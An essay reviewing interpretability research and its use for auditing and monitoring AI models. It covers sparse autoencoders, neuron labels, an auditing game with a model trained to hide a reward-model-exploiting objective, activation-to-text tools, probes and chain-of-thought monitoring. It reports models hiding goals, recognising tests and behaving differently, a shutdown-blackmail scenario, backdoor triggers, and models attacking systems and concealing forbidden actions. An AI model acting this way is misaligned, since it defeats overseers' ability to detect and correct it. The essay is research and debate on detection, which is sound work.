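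Nanda's team reported negative results in 2025 from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. The team has since given up ambitious reverse engineering to work on more immediate problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A sparse autoencoder that captures only part of what a model represents can still suggest useful hypotheses, but it is much less useful for jylin04's exact transparency, because the part it leaves out could contain dangerous knowledge.

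### Subjective labels

jylin04 thought that subjectivity might be the most fundamental of the three obstacles. Every neuron defines a function of the network's input:

F(input) = activation of that neuron

Researchers cannot work out this function for every possible image, so they sample it. Feature visualization starts at a random point and searches for one of the function's peaks, while a collection of photographs shows the function's value only for those photographs. But even if researchers knew F completely, they would not have a label for the neuron. If no engineer had labelled the last layer of a digit classifier, a researcher would notice that one neuron usually fires for things that look like a zero, but the match would be imperfect and the researcher would have no label to check it against. Researchers always face this problem with neurons in earlier layers, which no one has labelled.

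In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes to the answer "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes two unrelated subjects if judged by the texts that activate it, but has one simple job if judged by what it adds to the output. An automated description based on the activating texts did not mention John.

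jylin04 did not expect research to remove this subjectivity, but thought that some questions about F could have exact answers. Researchers could train very small networks on data that they had defined mathematically, such as points from two overlapping clouds, and check whether neurons model the data or only the boundary between the classes. Such simple data would contain no human concepts to find. Another hope was that a future network might do something like addition perfectly. Researchers would know exactly what it was computing, and could use that as a foothold for understanding the rest.

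Most later work instead judges a label by how well it predicts activations, which tests whether the label is more than one observer's impression. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

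Heap and colleagues found a serious weakness in this kind of scoring. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of various sizes, up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights, which cannot predict text. For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features and then took the marked-words test. Features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models, particularly for larger models. Scores fell to around chance only in a control that gave a word a new random code each time it appeared.

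Features in a random network can get accurate labels because the network still passes on information about which word it received. If a feature responds to the word "the", for example, its label can be accurate without describing anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few words.

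The labels can also be less precise than they look. *The Story So Far*, an account of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. It also reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results.

### Cammarata's return to neurons

By 2025 many researchers had concluded that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, and the methods for dividing them in other ways had little theory behind them. In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field, himself included, had misread its early evidence.

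His best evidence comes from InceptionV1. The Clarity team had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. He kept its size and training data the same, and now finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If the network had mixed its features because it had too few neurons, these changes should not have helped so much.

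Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that the Clarity team used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah had thought that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but he now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Another famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. This illustrates jylin04's point, because only the neuron's label has changed and its function F is the same.

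Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related uses as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, he looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations. He estimates that about 90 per cent of these have one main use, another 7 per cent have two related uses, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

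The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call "iy" and "do it yourself" two jobs. Superposition is also a separate question from whether neurons are mixed. The Alignment Forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways a neuron can be mixed without superposition, for instance when features are at right angles to one another but do not line up with individual neurons. So even if the mixed neurons have a harmless explanation, combinations of neurons may still carry further information. Cammarata agrees that it is still an open question how much combinations matter.

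According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. He also thought it stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

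In their November follow-up, Tigges and colleagues ran something close to jylin04's deletion test on a large scale. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen groups, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that weak activity matters little on average, but it could still matter a lot in rare cases, which are the ones that concern safety researchers.

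inneratom-ai pointed out that the test had left untouched one group of neurons that is always active. With that group included, the model needed 12 per cent of its active neurons to stay within the same 2.9 per cent limit. The same user then tested 23 models. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Cost is therefore still an obstacle even if every neuron has a good label, because explaining a single token in full could involve hundreds of thousands of them.

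Other studies have been more favourable to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons gave as sparse a description as autoencoder features, and they used neurons to trace circuits without training a second network. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. If that holds generally, a network can be readable without being modular in jylin04's sense. Shone and Dunlap's second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. All this work used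 models whose weights are public, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the same techniques would work on those companies' private designs.

These results also bear on Olah's curve, his prediction that middling models will be harder to read than either very simple or more capable ones. Cammarata trained versions of his improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but not the confused substitutes that Olah had expected. Since architecture made such a difference at a fixed size, the old comparison between AlexNet and InceptionV1 is also weaker evidence for the curve than it seemed. But Cammarata's range may not have included the dip, and size is only a rough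 guide to capability. inneratom-ai's figures don't settle the question because they measure how many neurons a model needs, not whether a person could understand them. Olah's prediction that concepts will become alien beyond human level is still untested. To test it, researchers would have to distinguish concepts that people lack from concepts that have only been described badly.

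## Using transparency to check and monitor AI systems

jylin04's last suggestion for future research was to write an end-to-end account of how transparency would make AGI safe. The post itself only lists possible ingredients. A full account would have to explain how inspectors know that they have missed nothing, and what developers do when an inspection turns up something bad.

Hubinger wrote in 2022 that he could feel good about humanity's chances only if people had powerful tools for seeing what models are doing during training. He distinguished tools that can discover some facts about a model from tools that can rule out dangerous properties anywhere in it. jylin04's argument about control depends on the second kind. Nanda collected 20 "theories of impact", or explanations of how interpretability research could make AI safer, including auditing models for deception, predicting what future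 systems will do, and Olah's microscope AI.

### Segerie's objections

In August 2023 the safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie examined Nanda's list in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* and disagreed with most of it. His main objection was that whatever people hope to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He thought this was particularly true of deception, where a model behaves well only to pass its tests. Deception was the main reason many people worked on interpretability, but he thought it was much simpler to put a model in a staged situation and watch what it did than to find the mechanism behind its behavior.

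He was also sceptical of "enumerative safety", in which researchers list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. This is close to jylin04's exact transparency. Segerie later gave an example of how it could fail. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave only when it sees a secret trigger phrase. If researchers train a sparse autoencoder on text without the trigger, its dictionary will have no feature for the bad behaviour, and the list will wrongly suggest that the model is safe. The list can also raise false alarms, since a model may use a "flattery" feature only to recognise flattery.

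Segerie softened some of this when he reviewed his own post. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he no longer thought that auditing a model for deception by looking inside it was out of reach. He also praised a 2023 study of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, in which researchers extracted chess concepts from it and taught them to expert players. The study is evidence for microscope AI, of the kind Filan had looked for in Go and not found. But Segerie expected general-purpose models to make such work unnecessary by teaching people directly. He still could not name a reverse-engineering technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

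If Segerie was right, most safety work at the time could be done without transparency. But jylin04's claim was about agents that must be safe in every situation they could encounter, and neither staged tests nor adversarial training can establish that an agent is that safe.

### Amodei's target and Nanda's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the opposite in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared testing an AI for deception by talking to it with asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. The answers may be informative, but they are obviously unreliable. He wanted a "brain scan" that would very probably find a wide range of problems in a model, including any tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan the model, try to fix the problems and scan it again, as doctors use MRIs before and after treatment.

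Amodei said he would bet strongly that such a scan would be possible within five to ten years. He worried that this was too late, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they worked. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also asked governments to make companies disclose how they test their models, and to use export controls on chips to gain time.

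Amodei's optimism came from the work on features and circuits. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the company had found about 3 per cent of them. The 2027 goal requires much less than exact transparency, since a scan could detect most problems without recovering every concept in a model.

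Nanda (2025) replied within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which argues against a view he had once held, that interpretability is the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. He later added a note admitting that Amodei had not explicitly gone that far. The reasoning he rejected is that a clever deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes, so people have to look at those. Nanda agreed that outward behaviour is weak evidence, but he objected that people who argued this way demanded rigour from behavioural tests and not from interpretability, which is limited by superposition and inaccurate tools.

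The hardest problem is showing that a network is not deceptive, because researchers who find no evidence of deception may have missed it. Nanda asked how much of the model they would need to understand to rule it out, whether 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent. One commenter suggested running only the part that people understand. Another replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

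Nanda concluded that no method in sight would give highly reliable safeguards (he suggested roughly 99.9 per cent) against an AI far more intelligent than people, although he was unsure what many AI researchers might discover. For the less powerful systems that would come first, he recommended a portfolio of imperfect checks, including interpretability.

The value of combining checks depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that reading a model's written reasoning misses 20 per cent of dangerous plans and checking its activations misses 50 per cent. If the failures are independent, only 10 per cent of plans get past both checks. If the activation check misses every plan that the first check missed, 20 per cent still get past both. Nanda argues that interpretability uses a different kind of evidence, so its failures should overlap less with those of other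 methods.

Nanda's argument counts heavily against using exact transparency for control, which in jylin04's sense requires inspectors to be confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability. It counts less against the claim that transparency is necessary. Nanda thinks behavioural methods are unreliable too, so transparency might be necessary for safety but not sufficient.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

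*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the best-known test of these claims on a language model, came out shortly before the two essays. In it, Marks and colleagues played a version of the auditing game that Olah's team devised for image classifiers.

Researchers gave a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 a secret objective. First they trained it on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One claimed error was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish. Then they trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits. Finally they trained it not to reveal this aim when questioned.

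Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour.

The result doesn't clearly show that transparency is necessary, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and nobody can tell which of the two it needed. Reading training data is not transparency in jylin04's sense. Amodei reported that some of the teams had used interpretability productively. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the interpretability tools in these earlier experiments worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour to the data responsible,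 which here meant the documents in which Marks and colleagues had described the errors in plain English. A model that goes wrong by accident may have no such documents in its training data, or only a few among billions.

The game may also have favored methods that use only a model's replies. A commenter on Nanda's essay noted that some of these methods had seemed very powerful on the same model, but thought they might do worse on a commercial chatbot. Companies put far more effort into making a product sound friendly than researchers put into a test model, so the product's replies may reveal less about what is going on inside it.

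### Turning activations into text

Anthropic returned to the same game in May 2026 with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it describes an activation in ordinary text instead of as a list of features. Researchers begin with three copies of a language model. They leave one unchanged and take activations from it. They train another, the verbalizer, to turn an activation into text, and the last, the reconstructor, to turn the text back into an activation:

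activation → verbalizer → text → reconstructor → rebuilt activation

The score measures how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, and training adjusts both the verbalizer and the reconstructor to improve it. The reconstructor's only input is the text, so the text has to carry information about the activation. Nobody has to know in advance what an activation means, so this method avoids jylin04's concern about the lack of an answer key.

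However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the training explicitly encourages the text to be readable or faithful. In principle, the two copies could settle on wording that helps the reconstructor but misleads a person. In practice, the explanations read like plausible interpretations, and they became more informative over training in all three Claude models tested. They mentioned details about a user, such as gender or occupation, that a careful reader could infer from the conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the explanation showed that the model already planned to end on "rabbit".

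The most important results for safety concern whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds something it could use to blackmail the engineer. In runs where Claude chose not to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about being tested, the explanations still included sentences such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In a test of whether Claude would do destructive things while coding, the explanations showed signs of such suspicion 16 per cent of the time, although Claude never expressed any. The figure was 26 per cent for problems in a popular coding benchmark and under 1 per cent for real conversations with users.

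The low figure for real conversations is reassuring because it means the tool does not find suspicion everywhere. It does not show whether the explanations reflect a belief that affects what Claude does, or only that the text looks artificial. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies by other means, including different interpretability techniques and altered prompts.

In the auditing game, AI agents acted as the auditor. Without access to the training data, agents with the new tool found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Agents without the tool succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is better evidence for transparency than the 2025 game, because the extra successes came from the model's activations rather than from documents about its objective.

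It is still a long way from control. If twenty attempts at 13 per cent each were independent, there would be about a 94 per cent chance that at least one was right. But they may all fail for the same reason, and the auditor would still have to pick out the right answer. The players also knew that there was something to find. Without that knowledge, developers checking a new model would have to decide whether an audit that found nothing meant that the model was safe. Judging by these figures, Anthropic also seems well short of Amodei's goal for 2027, now only weeks away, at least for hidden motives.

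The explanations can be wrong. For example, one attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. A reader can catch that error by looking at the original text, but can't check an invented claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them independently. The method also takes too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript, or to monitor a model throughout training as jylin04 had hoped, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads.

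### Monitoring models while they work

Monitoring a model in use calls for a method that takes less compute. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations, for example from honest and dishonest answers. Like a neuron, it computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the monitor raises an alarm if the result exceeds a chosen threshold. Running a probe takes almost no compute, but it can detect only what its makers thought to label, and it does not give anything close to an exact account of a network. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also produces a podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called a boring technique that works. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a "lens" that also takes little compute, because it applies a single linear map at each layer to read out concepts the model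 is using. It needs no labelled examples of each concept.

For some time developers had an even easier option, which was to have one model read another's reasoning for signs of bad intent. Many language models write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended the practice but warned that it was imperfect and might not last. Nanda thought it an easier gain than interpretability, reasoning that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down its intermediate steps. A commenter on his essay thought it reasonably likely that the models most in need of control would be able to reason in ways that people could not read.

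By the end of 2026 the commenter's worry looked justified. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute also warned that month, in its *Technical primer* (2026), that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. This evidence strengthens jylin04's case for transparency more than any success in interpretability has. If a model does more of its thinking without writing it down, the main alternative to white-box monitoring is to judge the model by its actions.

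### Why two leading teams changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced its "pragmatic" turn a year earlier, in December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues were disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including their own. Existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts also tend to compensate, which makes deletion tests like the ones jylin04 proposed harder to interpret. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things worth investigating, such as cheating on tasks and behaving differently when tested.

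The team now starts from a practical problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising the tests. Lindsey's team computed the difference between the activations produced by two contrasting prompts, which gave a direction roughly representing "this is a test". When the researchers subtracted that direction from the model's activations, misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Directions found by sparse autoencoders, which researchers had worked on for years, did no better.

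Nanda, Engels and colleagues cite the case as proof that partial understanding can be enough, and it does show that people can use a model's internals to repair a broken test without exact transparency. They also acknowledge that editing activations can have side effects. The edit itself might have caused some of the behaviour counted in the 8 per cent.

A commenter on the team's post objected to choosing research by its expected use, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, especially before they had thought of them. The team claims that an additional researcher is likely to achieve more by working on practical problems, but not that ambitious work should stop. Nanda himself has gone further. According to a summary by Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding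 deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Anthropic's interpretability team followed in December 2026, turning to work that could help safety within about 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason was disappointment with the older programme, since a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey puts more weight on demand from investigators. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so and what had led to it. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour, and to catch bad behaviour that never appears in the model's written reasoning.

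Anthropic now monitors deployed models using systems built on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence. Control in jylin04's sense would require them to be that reliable, at least when a model's written reasoning no longer shows what it is doing.
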